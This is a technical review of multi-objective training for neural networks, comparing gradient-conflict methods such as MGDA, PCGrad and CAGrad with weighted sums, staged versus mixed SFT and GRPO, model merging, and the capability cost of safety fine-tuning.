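*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tests PCGrad, CAGrad and a noisy version of MGDA on a two-objective problem with Gaussian noise. All three failed to reach the Pareto front from some starting points, while MGDA with exact gradients reached it from all of them.

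One remedy is to increase the batch size as training goes on, which reduces the noise and, with it, the bias. The existing proof covers only convex losses and requires the batch size to grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a batch that starts at 32 examples would reach 320,000 by step 10,000. Gradient accumulation, which *GCond* (2025) builds on, saves memory by adding up gradients over several smaller batches, but it uses just as many examples.

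MoCo, the method that Fernnado and colleagues propose, keeps a running estimate $y_m$ of each task's gradient and updates it with the new noisy gradient $h_m$:

$$y_m\leftarrow y_m-\beta\,(y_m-h_m)$$

It then computes both the weights and the step from these steadier estimates. The batch size can stay fixed, but the method must store a vector for each objective, with one entry per shared parameter. For eight objectives and 8 billion shared parameters, these vectors take 128 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) points out that the analysis also requires on the order of $K^{10}$ steps for $K$ objectives, which is ten billion steps for ten objectives, ignoring constants.

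Another remedy is to use independent batches for the weights and the gradients. In the one-parameter example, task 2's weight is then 0 or 0.5 regardless of the gradient it multiplies, and the expected direction is 1, the correct value. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) and Xiao and colleagues propose methods of this kind. Xiao and colleagues' method, SDMGrad, adjusts the weights by gradient steps that involve products of the tasks' gradients. It takes the two factors of each product from different batches because noise inflates a squared gradient, which is also why Wu, Samanta and colleagues split their batches. This requires at least three batches per step.

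The remedy with the least overhead is to apply momentum to the weights, averaging them over many steps so that any single batch has little influence. This requires storing only one number per task. In the example, the weights settle near 0.75 and 0.25, and the expected direction is again close to 1. But the weights lag behind changes in the gradients, and the convergence proof for this approach assumes that the losses are bounded.

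Xiao and colleagues also compare how many samples are proven to be enough for various methods to come within $\varepsilon$ of Pareto stationarity. For several methods, the number is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if the direction may differ from MGDA's. If the direction must also stay within $\varepsilon$ of MGDA's, the order rises to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for SDMGrad and $\varepsilon^{-10}$ for MoCo. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, this is an increase from 100 samples to a million for SDMGrad and ten billion for MoCo. These are upper bounds, but they suggest that avoiding conflict at every step takes far more samples than converging.

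### The case for a plain weighted sum

Kurin and colleagues argued that researchers had underestimated the simplest baseline, an equally weighted sum of all the losses. They compared it with MGDA, PCGrad and several other algorithms in the same test pipeline, and gave every method standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping. The benchmarks were pairs of overlapping digits, 40 attributes of face photographs (CelebA), street scenes (Cityscapes), and 10 or 50 simulated robot tasks. No algorithm consistently beat the sum. Some comparisons used only three runs, so they could have missed small real differences.

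PCGrad took about 35 times as long to run as the weighted sum on the 40 face attributes. On the 50 robot tasks, one run took 15 hours with the weighted sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. Sener and Koltun's shortcut, which uses gradients with respect to the encoder's output instead of its parameters, greatly reduces the computation MGDA needs, but it requires a separate head for each task.

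Algorithms that adjust conflicting gradients may work as regularisers. When Kurin and colleagues removed other regularisation on CelebA, the model trained on the plain sum reached training losses close to their minimum and then overfitted. Models trained with the gradient-adjusting algorithms overfitted later, and MGDA left a higher training loss. On this account, MGDA helps because it fails to minimise the sum, and early stopping has the same effect without a special algorithm.

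In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights. They trained translation models with 120 million parameters from English into French and a second language. Varying French's share of the batch from 10% to 90% traced a curve of trade-offs between the two languages. When the second language was Chinese or German, the results of MGDA, PCGrad and the other algorithms all fell on that curve. The algorithms' weights hardly changed during most runs, so they were in effect fixed weightings that the researchers had not chosen.

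Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French. A weight split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages on held-out text, and the algorithms that adjust gradients did clearly worse because they stayed near equal weights. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues instead used that time to train a model with four times as many layers, which improved the whole trade-off curve.

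They also showed that a coarse search over learning rates can easily produce a false improvement. Researchers often try only three, each ten times the last. Shifting that grid changed the best result by six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so error bars from repeated seeds are weak evidence of whether a new algorithm is better.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, offer a reason why reducing gradient conflict often fails to help. They compared joint and separate training on image and language tasks at equal training loss. Where joint training helped or hurt a task's performance on new examples, the difference appeared long before the training loss settled. More gradient conflict was associated with worse optimisation but had little or no correlation with performance on new examples. An algorithm can therefore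 reduce conflict and improve optimisation without changing the test score. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues fit this pattern.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves a limitation of tuned weighted sums. It studies $k$ tasks that share the same inputs and each predict one number, using a linear encoder that computes $q$ features and a linear head for each task. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its own best loss at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights find it. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete, and a weighted sum may be unable to reach some balanced compromises, however its weights are tuned.

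Suppose, for example, that the correct answers for three tasks each have a variance of 1, every pair has a correlation of $-0.2$, and the encoder has room for one feature. One feature gives every task a loss of 0.64, and no other feature lowers one task's loss without raising another's. For any two of the tasks, another feature gives each a loss of 0.4 but leaves the third with a loss of 1. If the weights add up to 1, at least one task has a weight of 1/3 or less, and the feature that leaves out that task gives a weighted loss of at most $0.4+0.6/3=0.6$. This is lower than the 0.64 from the balanced feature, so minimizing a weighted sum never selects the balanced feature.

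Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single feature, weighted sums reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some tasks' answers can make all the correlations zero or positive. Under mild technical assumptions, if not, they miss part of it. In the example, reversing one task changes the signs of two correlations, so at least one is always negative. If the signs of the correlations were random and independent, the condition would hold half the time for three tasks and once in 64 times for five. A similar condition applies when $q=k-1$, but the cases between these two widths remain unproved.

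In an experiment with the torques of three robot joints and one feature, Hu and colleagues tried 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered where the model did well on one or two of the joints. Two versions of MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached, although the theory doesn't guarantee that MGDA will find such solutions.

This result can be reconciled with the earlier experiments. The translation experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem because two tasks always satisfy the one-feature condition, since reversing one of them is enough. Many of Kurin and colleagues' comparisons involved more tasks, but the models were scored by average performance, which is close to what an equally weighted sum optimises. A model that does poorly on one of three tasks can have a better average than a balanced model.

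The theorem also allows balance to be achieved without MGDA. Chen and colleagues describe Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted loss (measured from a reference value) instead of the sum. With suitable weights it can reach every Pareto-optimal point, and in the example it would choose a loss of 0.64 for each task, but the maximum has kinks, which slow gradient descent. Hu and colleagues suggest picking one of several trained networks at random for each input. In the example, three networks that each ignore a different task would give every task an average loss of 0.6, lower than the balanced network's 0.64. However, every answer would come from a network that ignores one of the tasks, which would be a problem if that task were safety.

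It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Their representations have thousands of dimensions ($q$), far more than the number of objectives their developers usually balance ($k$). But a task in the theorem needs only one feature, whereas tasks such as mathematics or conversation need many.

### Choosing weights, reducing noise and taking turns

Tuning the weights also takes time, which comparisons often leave out. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a three-task version of Cityscapes, equal weights gave results 10.6% worse on average than separate models, while the best of 20 sets of weights gave results 1.4% better. Those 20 runs took far longer than a single run of MGDA would have.

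They then looked for signs that a set of weights is good. Across 19 weightings of the Cityscapes tasks, the better ones had gradients of similar size and losses of similar scale, while the angle between the gradients was a poor guide. AutoScale uses the first part of a training run to find weights that even out one of these measures, then keeps those weights for the rest. These results add to the evidence that imbalance matters more than conflict, but only for images and driving scenes. In the language-model experiments of Wu, Samanta and colleagues described earlier, favouring tasks with large gradients did harm, which is at least consistent with the idea that evening out gradient sizes helps.

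Cao, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Calibrated Gradient-based Multi-Task Learning*, blame noise for much of the apparent conflict. On Cityscapes, larger batches reduced the share of steps in which the tasks' gradients conflicted. On a benchmark of indoor scenes, they also improved the results of MGDA, CAGrad and a related algorithm, FairGrad. To get this benefit without large batches, their method, VarGrad, replaces a task's gradient $g_k$ at step $k$ with

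$$m_k=g_k-\beta\,(g_{k-1}-m_{k-1})$$

This formula can't have its intended effect. Subtracting $g_k$ from both sides gives $m_k-g_k=\beta(m_{k-1}-g_{k-1})$. The published algorithm starts with both $m$ and $g$ at zero, so their difference stays zero and the corrected gradient always equals the raw one. The code may include a scaling factor that is missing from the equations.

The reported gains are real enough to need some explanation. On the two-task version of Cityscapes, adding VarGrad to FairGrad cut the average drop in performance, relative to training a separate model for each task, from 5.2% to 2.6%. An older method that weights each task by its estimated uncertainty, without computing separate gradients, had already reached 5.9%. The comparison includes no tuned fixed weights, and the experiments covered images and molecules.

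*Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning* (Patapati and Srinivasan, 2025) presents SON-GOKU, which puts conflicting tasks in separate training steps instead of combining their gradients. It averages each task's recent gradients and marks every pair of tasks whose averages have a cosine below $-\tau$. It then groups the tasks so that no marked pair shares a group, trains one group per step, and redoes the grouping at regular intervals. If no task conflicts with more than $\Delta$ others, $\Delta+1$ groups are enough, so no task goes more than $\Delta$ steps without an update. The gradients in a group of $k$ tasks can't cancel out completely if $\tau(k-1) < 1$. With $\tau=0.2$, this guarantee covers groups of up to five tasks.

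Patapati and Srinivasan also claim that taking turns can lower the total loss more than one joint step with the same gradients and step size. But subtracting the same vectors one at a time or all together gives the same parameters, so the theorem compares two bounds on the loss rather than the actual losses. In practice, each group's gradient is recomputed after the previous group's step, so the results can differ, but when the steps are small the difference comes only from curvature. Later steps can also undo earlier ones, as the chat step did to the mathematics step in *One Step, One Lead*. The method improved on its competitors across six datasets of images, time series and mixed media, none of which involved a large language model.

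### A test on language models

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, applied MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad to language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main obstacle was memory, because each language needs its own gradient. Large training runs already process gradients in blocks called buckets, so Hoang and colleagues ran the chosen algorithm on one bucket at a time and then discarded the separate gradients. This requires only one bucket of extra memory, however many languages there are.

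Treating the buckets separately weakens MGDA's guarantee. Suppose two buckets hold one parameter each, with task gradients $g_1=(1,-9)$ and $g_2=(-9,1)$. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel the first coordinate, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 cancel the second, so bucket-level MGDA stops. Yet a step against the average gradient, $(-4,-4)$, would improve both tasks at a rate of 32. Every Pareto-optimal point still satisfies this stopping condition, but so do some points where every objective could easily improve. Bucket-level CAGrad with $c$ below 1 avoids this problem because it stops only where the gradient of the average loss is zero.

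The training data were 1,630 English conversations and reasoning examples, translated to cover eight languages. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks in these languages. "Balanced SFT" means SFT with equal amounts of data in each language.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Balanced SFT | MGDA | CAGrad | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
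| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.2 |

All three algorithms beat balanced fine-tuning on every model, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The gains were 0.9 to 2.7 points in five languages absent from the training data. This is the best evidence so far that such algorithms can help a language model of useful size.

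It is less certain that the algorithms help by resolving conflicts. On the Qwen models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score, and much of the algorithms' advantage comes from avoiding that loss. The three algorithms follow quite different rules, yet their scores on each model are within 0.7 points of one another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's gradients also mostly agreed across languages to begin with. All of this would fit the explanation Kurin and colleagues gave for vision models, that the algorithms protect against overfitting. The baselines used either the natural or an equal mixture of languages. Separating the two explanations would require sweeping the language weights, the learning rate and the number of training steps for ordinary fine-tuning on the same models.

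## Training language models on several domains, together or in sequence

A developer who leaves the gradients alone still has to decide when the model trains on each domain. Mixing puts all the data into a single run. Staging trains on one domain after another. Merging starts with several specialists, each trained on one domain from the same initial parameters $\theta_0$, and adds up their changes:

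$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of specialist $i$. Setting $\lambda=1$ adds the changes in full, and setting $\lambda$ to one over the number of specialists averages them.

### Forgetting without conflict

If training is short enough, all three procedures produce the same model. Suppose each of two domains gets one gradient step of size $\eta$. Mixing (with the two losses summed) and merging (with $\lambda=1$) both end at $\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)$. Staging computes the gradient for domain B at the point that the step on domain A has reached, so to second order it ends at

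$$\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2 H_B\,g_A$$

The extra term depends on the curvature $H_B$ and grows with the square of the step. Large differences between the procedures therefore arise as training moves the model away from its starting point. A conflict between the gradients at the starting point affects all three procedures in the same way.

Training in stages can also do harm when the objectives are compatible. Suppose a model has two parameters and squared-error losses. Task A requires $w_1=1$ and task B requires $w_1+w_2=0$, so $(1,-1)$ satisfies both. Training starts from $(0,0)$, which already satisfies task B.

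| Procedure | Final $(w_1,w_2)$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Staging, A then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Merging, changes added | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Merging, changes averaged | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training on B does nothing to preserve the solution for A, so the model forgets part of it. Training on A and then B again cuts the loss on A to 0.06, and further rounds bring the model closer to the shared solution. Merging, by contrast, fails because the specialist for B had nothing to learn, so it contributes no change that could compensate for the change from the specialist for A.

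### Staged SFT collapses where mixed SFT works

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares mixing domains with training on them in stages, under both SFT and GRPO. The experiments trained LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The staged runs covered mathematics first, then science, code and logic. The logic task consists of puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

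| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 | |
| Mixed SFT | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 | +7.4% |
| Staged SFT | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 | −23.1% |
| Mixed GRPO | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 | +12.6% |
| Staged GRPO | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 | +24.9% |

The headline figure for staged SFT comes mostly from the logic puzzles, where the score fell from 31.0 to 9.0, a relative loss of 71%. The average loss on the other three tasks is only 7%. The reported margins of error range from 1.0 to 2.8 points, so the differences in code could easily be noise, but the 22-point drop in logic is too large to be.

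The pattern also appeared without LoRA. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the parameters, staged SFT lowered the average over six benchmarks by 8.3 points, while mixed SFT raised it by 5.2. On a 7-billion-parameter model, staged SFT lost 11.7 points and mixed SFT gained 4.7. Staged GRPO gained 10.2 points on the smaller model and 7.5 on the larger, slightly more than mixed GRPO both times. However, both models belong to the same family and had already undergone heavy SFT, which may make a model unusually easy to damage by training on solutions written in a different style.

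The collapse looks much more like forgetting than like conflict between the tasks, which is the explanation Zhu and colleagues give. Mixed SFT improved all four tasks at once, so one set of parameters can serve them all, as in the example with two parameters. The cosines between the changes from separate SFT runs were also mostly positive, between 0.1 and 1, with exceptions such as mathematics and code. In a supplementary derivation in the paper, the SFT gradients of different tasks point nearly the same way, so to first order a gradient step on one task also lowers the loss on the others.

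Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the logic score, because logic was trained last and no later stage could have erased it. The damage probably happened earlier, since SFT on mathematics alone cut the logic score from 31 to 15 and SFT on science alone cut it to 10. This doesn't explain why the final stage failed to repair the damage, when SFT on logic raised the undamaged model's score to 35. The model may have learned to write solutions too long to finish. Zhu and colleagues cut their SFT examples off at 8,000 tokens, so some may have had no ending. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show whether they were unfinished.

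### Why GRPO changes the model less

Zhu and colleagues explain the advantage of GRPO by the way it scores answers against one another. Let $S_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $k$, and let $\bar S$ be the average over the $G$ answers to a prompt. The advantages $A_k$ sum to zero, so subtracting $\bar S$ from every gradient leaves the update unchanged:

$$\frac1G\sum_k A_kS_k=\frac1G\sum_k A_k(S_k-\bar S)$$

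In GRPO, whatever all the answers have in common cancels, leaving only their differences, while in SFT nothing cancels this way. Zhu and colleagues use this to bound the inner product between two tasks' gradients. The bound for SFT is the product of the gradients' typical lengths, while the bound for GRPO is the product of the typical spreads around $\bar S$, which should be smaller.

Their measurements fit this account at first sight. SFT's changes had an average length of 7.4, compared with 0.03 for GRPO's. The cosine between GRPO's changes for different tasks was about 0.00001, as expected for unrelated directions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

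The inner product of any two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the bound predicts only that short updates interfere less, not that they are orthogonal.

The cancellation may also matter little. If the answers come from the model's own distribution, the expected value of $S_k$ is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The average $\bar S$ is then only sampling noise. With 16 answers per prompt, its squared length is about a sixteenth that of a single answer's gradient, so removing it changes little. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that the differences were only about a tenth as long as the gradients. This may reflect their sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words and can create a direction common to the gradients that is absent at a temperature of 1.

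SFT also used a learning rate about three times as high as GRPO's and, for mathematics and code, different datasets. It trained on another model's solutions, whereas GRPO trains on the model's own. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the data's source from that of the training objective by adding an intermediate method, SFT on the model's own correct answers. The table gives the length of the parameter change each method produced in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

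| Training | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on fixed answers | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| GRPO | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Training on the model's own answers shortens the change to about a third, and switching to GRPO shortens it to about a third of that. So the source of the data matters roughly as much as the objective. GRPO's changes are 8 to 11 times shorter than SFT's here, which suggests that much of the 250-fold ratio comes from the particular set-up that produced it.

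Ren and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that ignores answers with negative advantages. The remaining advantages no longer sum to zero, and specialists trained this way lost more performance when merged. This supports Zhu and colleagues' account, although ignoring these answers also changes what the model learns in other ways.

The distance a model moves does not fully explain the harm. When Ren and colleagues moved a specialist in a random direction, its performance hardly changed, but moving an SFT specialist just as far toward a merged model clearly damaged it. This fits the evidence that harm lies in a few sensitive directions. Zhu and colleagues found that adding the changes of the SFT specialists left the 1.5-billion-parameter model 9.2 points below its starting average, and averaging them left it 8.7 points below. Averaging moves the model only a quarter as far along the same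 line, so it should have done much less harm if distance were the main problem.

The best support for their account comes from an experiment with the sampling temperature. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 made the answers to each prompt more varied and improved the mathematics specialist. But the merged model's accuracy peaked at about 0.65 and then fell, as expected if more varied answers increase interference. A cleaner test would compare SFT and GRPO models at the same distance from their starting point.

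### Staged reinforcement learning also forgets

Training on one domain with GRPO can still reduce performance on another. In the staged run of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by Ding and colleagues, described earlier, the mathematics score fell by almost nine points during the later stages, although the full gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly orthogonal. The parameter changes were also sparse, with 77% to 89% of the parameters in each specialist moving by less than $10^{-7}$. Zhu and colleagues regard both properties as protective, but they did not prevent forgetting in this model.

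| Training | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate specialists | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |
| Joint | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
| Staged | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| Staged, then all four domains again | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| Staged, then mathematics again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

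Joint training preserved mathematics performance much better than training in stages did, but it had the lowest code score. Adding a short return to mathematics at the end of staged training restored nearly all of the lost mathematics performance and only slightly reduced performance in the other domains. These are single training runs, so differences of about a point between the averages mean little. The loss and recovery in mathematics are much larger, and a model from the Phi family showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

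The quick recovery suggests that the later stages displaced the mathematical ability without destroying it. Ding and colleagues offer an explanation based on curvature. If the mathematics loss has curvature $\mu$ in the displaced directions, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ removes a share of about $\alpha\mu$ of the displacement, so the steep directions, where a small change does the most harm, are also the quickest to repair. Their theorem covers plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, so it doesn't guarantee quick recovery for GRPO with an adaptive optimizer.

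Zhu and colleagues found no comparable loss in their staged runs under GRPO, which may have to do with their choice of tasks. They did find an exception with a specialist trained on games such as Sudoku and mazes. Merging it with the mathematics specialist lowered performance by 4% on mathematics and 6% on the games.

### Merging specialists or training jointly

Reinforcement learning specialists generally lose less performance than SFT specialists when merged. Ren and colleagues merged their models in pairs with TIES, a method that drops the smallest parameter changes and, where two specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions, keeps only the larger change. They report an average loss of 19% for SFT and 7.1% for GRPO over five tasks. The SFT loss should be 23%, because the five scores before merging average 65.1, not 61.5 as printed. Scores on knights-and-knaves puzzles again fell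 the most, by 58% for SFT and 24% for GRPO. On the other four tasks, GRPO specialists lost at most 5%. The results table has no error bars.

Reporting merged models' performance as a percentage of the specialists' can make merging look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues found that simply adding together the changes from GRPO training retained 94% of the specialists' performance on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 95% on the larger one. But the models had already reached 80% and 90% of the specialists' performance before any of this training. The merged models kept 6.6 points of the specialists' 9.3-point average gain on the smaller model and 3.3 of 6.5 points on the larger one. A short round of further training on 5% of the data then brought both slightly above the specialists.

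*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares merged models with joint training on the same data, using AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. McClendon trained LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy tasks, on medium tasks and on both together. The jointly trained model completed 16.1% of 168 test tasks, with a 95% interval of 10.7% to 21.4%. Two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5%, and the original model completed 6.6%.

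The comparison found no clear difference between the methods, but it does not show that they are equally good. The joint model solved 12 tasks that the TIES merge missed, and the TIES merge solved 9 that the joint model missed. If the models continued to disagree at this rate, a gap of 1.8 points would reach two standard errors only with roughly 1,600 tasks. Each model also comes from a single training run.

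The models do differ on a finer score, the average share of a task's automatic checks that a model passes. The joint model scored 0.539 and the merged ones 0.446 and 0.459, a gap that is statistically significant across tasks. McClendon warns against reading much into this, partly because one specialist beat the merged models on this score but not on completed tasks. But this score was also the reward during training, so joint training did better on the quantity that training maximized. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds would show whether the gap is stable.

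McClendon's specialists were also less orthogonal than those of Zhu and colleagues. The cosine between the weight changes of McClendon's specialists rose from 0.002 after one round of training to about 0.10 after nine. Random adapters of the same shape give less than 0.0001, and two checkpoints from the same run give about 0.8. The specialists had therefore learned something in common, as expected from training on two difficulty levels of the same benchmark. A very low cosine may partly reflect short training.

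Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, using Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It covered mathematics, science, code, instruction following and workplace tool use. Besides merging and joint GRPO, they tested distillation from several teachers, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of the specialist for the question's domain. The methods' average scores were close, at 62.3 to 63.7 on the smaller model and 53.2 to 54.6 on the larger. They sampled 32 answers per question, which reduces sampling noise but not variation between training runs.

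The averages hide a consistent weakness in instruction following. On the harder of two benchmarks, the specialist based on the smaller model scored 49.0, compared with 47.3 for distillation, 41.0 for merging and 39.8 for joint training. With the larger model, joint training beat the mathematics specialist by about seven points on two competition papers, but raised the score on the easier instruction benchmark only from 83.3 to 83.9. Mathematics, science and code helped one another, but instruction following gained little from the other domains and improved only in proportion to its share of the prompts. Its smaller share in mixed training could therefore explain the weakness without any conflict between domains.

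Training on several domains together can push a score below its starting point, which dilution cannot explain. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case at T-Tech, a technology company that built one model to serve more than 200 internal applications. Supervised fine-tuning on mixed domains worked about as well as separate fine-tuning for each domain, but joint reinforcement learning with GRPO was less reliable. In trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, training on both function calling (the use of software tools) and instruction following raised the instruction score from 73.1 to 80.1 but cut the English function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a third reward for general quality restored function calling but cut the instruction score to 68.7.

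Limiting each batch to one domain, with the same three rewards, brought the instruction score back to 73.7. Either batching matters a good deal or repeated runs vary by several points, so the decline is weaker evidence about the rewards themselves. The company then compared methods on the 32-billion-parameter model it meant to deploy.

| Training after mixed SFT | Instruction following | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian | In-house requests |
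|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 | 66.0 |
| Three specialists, merged in the best order | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| The same specialists, general one merged second | 77.0 | 67.8 | 61.3 | 65.1 |
| Joint GRPO | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 70.3 |
| GRPO for general quality, then joint GRPO | 78.6 | 72.1 | 65.3 | 70.5 |

Across five combinations of late checkpoints, the best merge's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for instruction following and 0.4 for function calling. The deficits of joint GRPO are many times larger than these standard deviations, which don't include variation from retraining the models.

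Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that joint training is fragile and merging is easier to control. But when they merged the same specialists in a different order, the result was about as bad as joint training at following instructions and worse on in-house requests. They had to try every order and search for the merging weights, and they have no rule for choosing either for other specialists. The joint run that nearly matched the best merge combined staging with mixing. It used 1.7 times the training budget of the other joint runs, but the merged model also required three separate runs.

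### What developers have disclosed

Developers often give organizational reasons for merging models. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers trained specialist models and merged their weights to avoid spending time stabilizing reinforcement learning on mixed domains. Each specialist also needed less computing power, and separate teams could train them on separate clusters with their own settings. The developers present merging as preparation for mixed training later, so their decision to merge is weak evidence that merging produces a better model.

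Others use specialists as teachers, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.5 Super. *ACLArena* (2026) describes Rio 3.5, a model released by the city government of Rio de Janeiro, whose developers merged two existing models and then trained the merged model with a stronger teacher. In the comparison by Wu, Yang and colleagues, distillation took less than a fifth as much compute as training the specialists, but the method used the most compute in total because the specialists have to be trained first. The distilled model also rarely outperformed the specialists.

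Merging methods are starting to take account of the inputs that each specialist uses. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines mathematics and code specialists of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by recording the covariance $G_d$ of each layer's inputs in domain $d$ and then solving for the layer's weights directly. A standard least-squares solution to this kind of problem is

$$W=\Big(\sum_d W_dG_d\Big)\Big(\sum_d G_d\Big)^{-1}$$

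which gives each specialist more influence over the input directions that vary most in its own domain. It resembles the preconditioning that corrects gradients for uneven data. The combined model was more accurate on average than either specialist. That is a modest achievement, because neither specialist had trained on the other's domain, but it required no gradient steps.

Some developers now handle safety like any other domain. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends a finished 7-billion-parameter model with separately trained components for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Microsoft instead placed safety near the end when it trained MAI-Thinking-1, according to *ACLArena*. It first fine-tuned the model on filtered answers from several specialists, then used a light stage of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce needless refusals. That stage included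 some science, mathematics and coding data so that the model would keep its reasoning ability.

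## What safety training costs in capability, and where the two collide

Training a model to be safe can make it worse at mathematics, science or programming. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or, more broadly, the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement, in which models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters were given a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as writing Python functions, but large models did about as well with it as without it. Deleting the prompt restored the original model, whereas losses from training persist because training changes the parameters.

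The size of the tax also matters for safety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, warns that developers may not adopt an alignment technique with a high tax.

### Two ways to measure the tax

Most studies measure how much capability a separate safety stage removes by comparing a finished model's scores before and after training it on safety data. Joint training has no separate safety stage, so the natural comparison is with an identical run that leaves out the safety objective. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies this comparison to a single update. To first order, adding the safety gradient to a reasoning update reduces the improvement in reasoning only when the two gradients conflict. Over a whole run, part of the measured capability loss can also come from dilution, if safety examples replace mathematics examples.

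### Safety training after reasoning training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length, and gave it five passes of SFT over about 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every dangerous question is followed by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. SafeChain has long and varied reasoning before each answer. The last column of the table gives the percentage of 1,000 test questions that the model answered harmfully, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

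| Model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

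The amount of capability lost for a given gain in safety varied a good deal between models. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, it lowered the score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO lost capability without becoming safer, its loss is better described as damage than as a tradeoff for safety.

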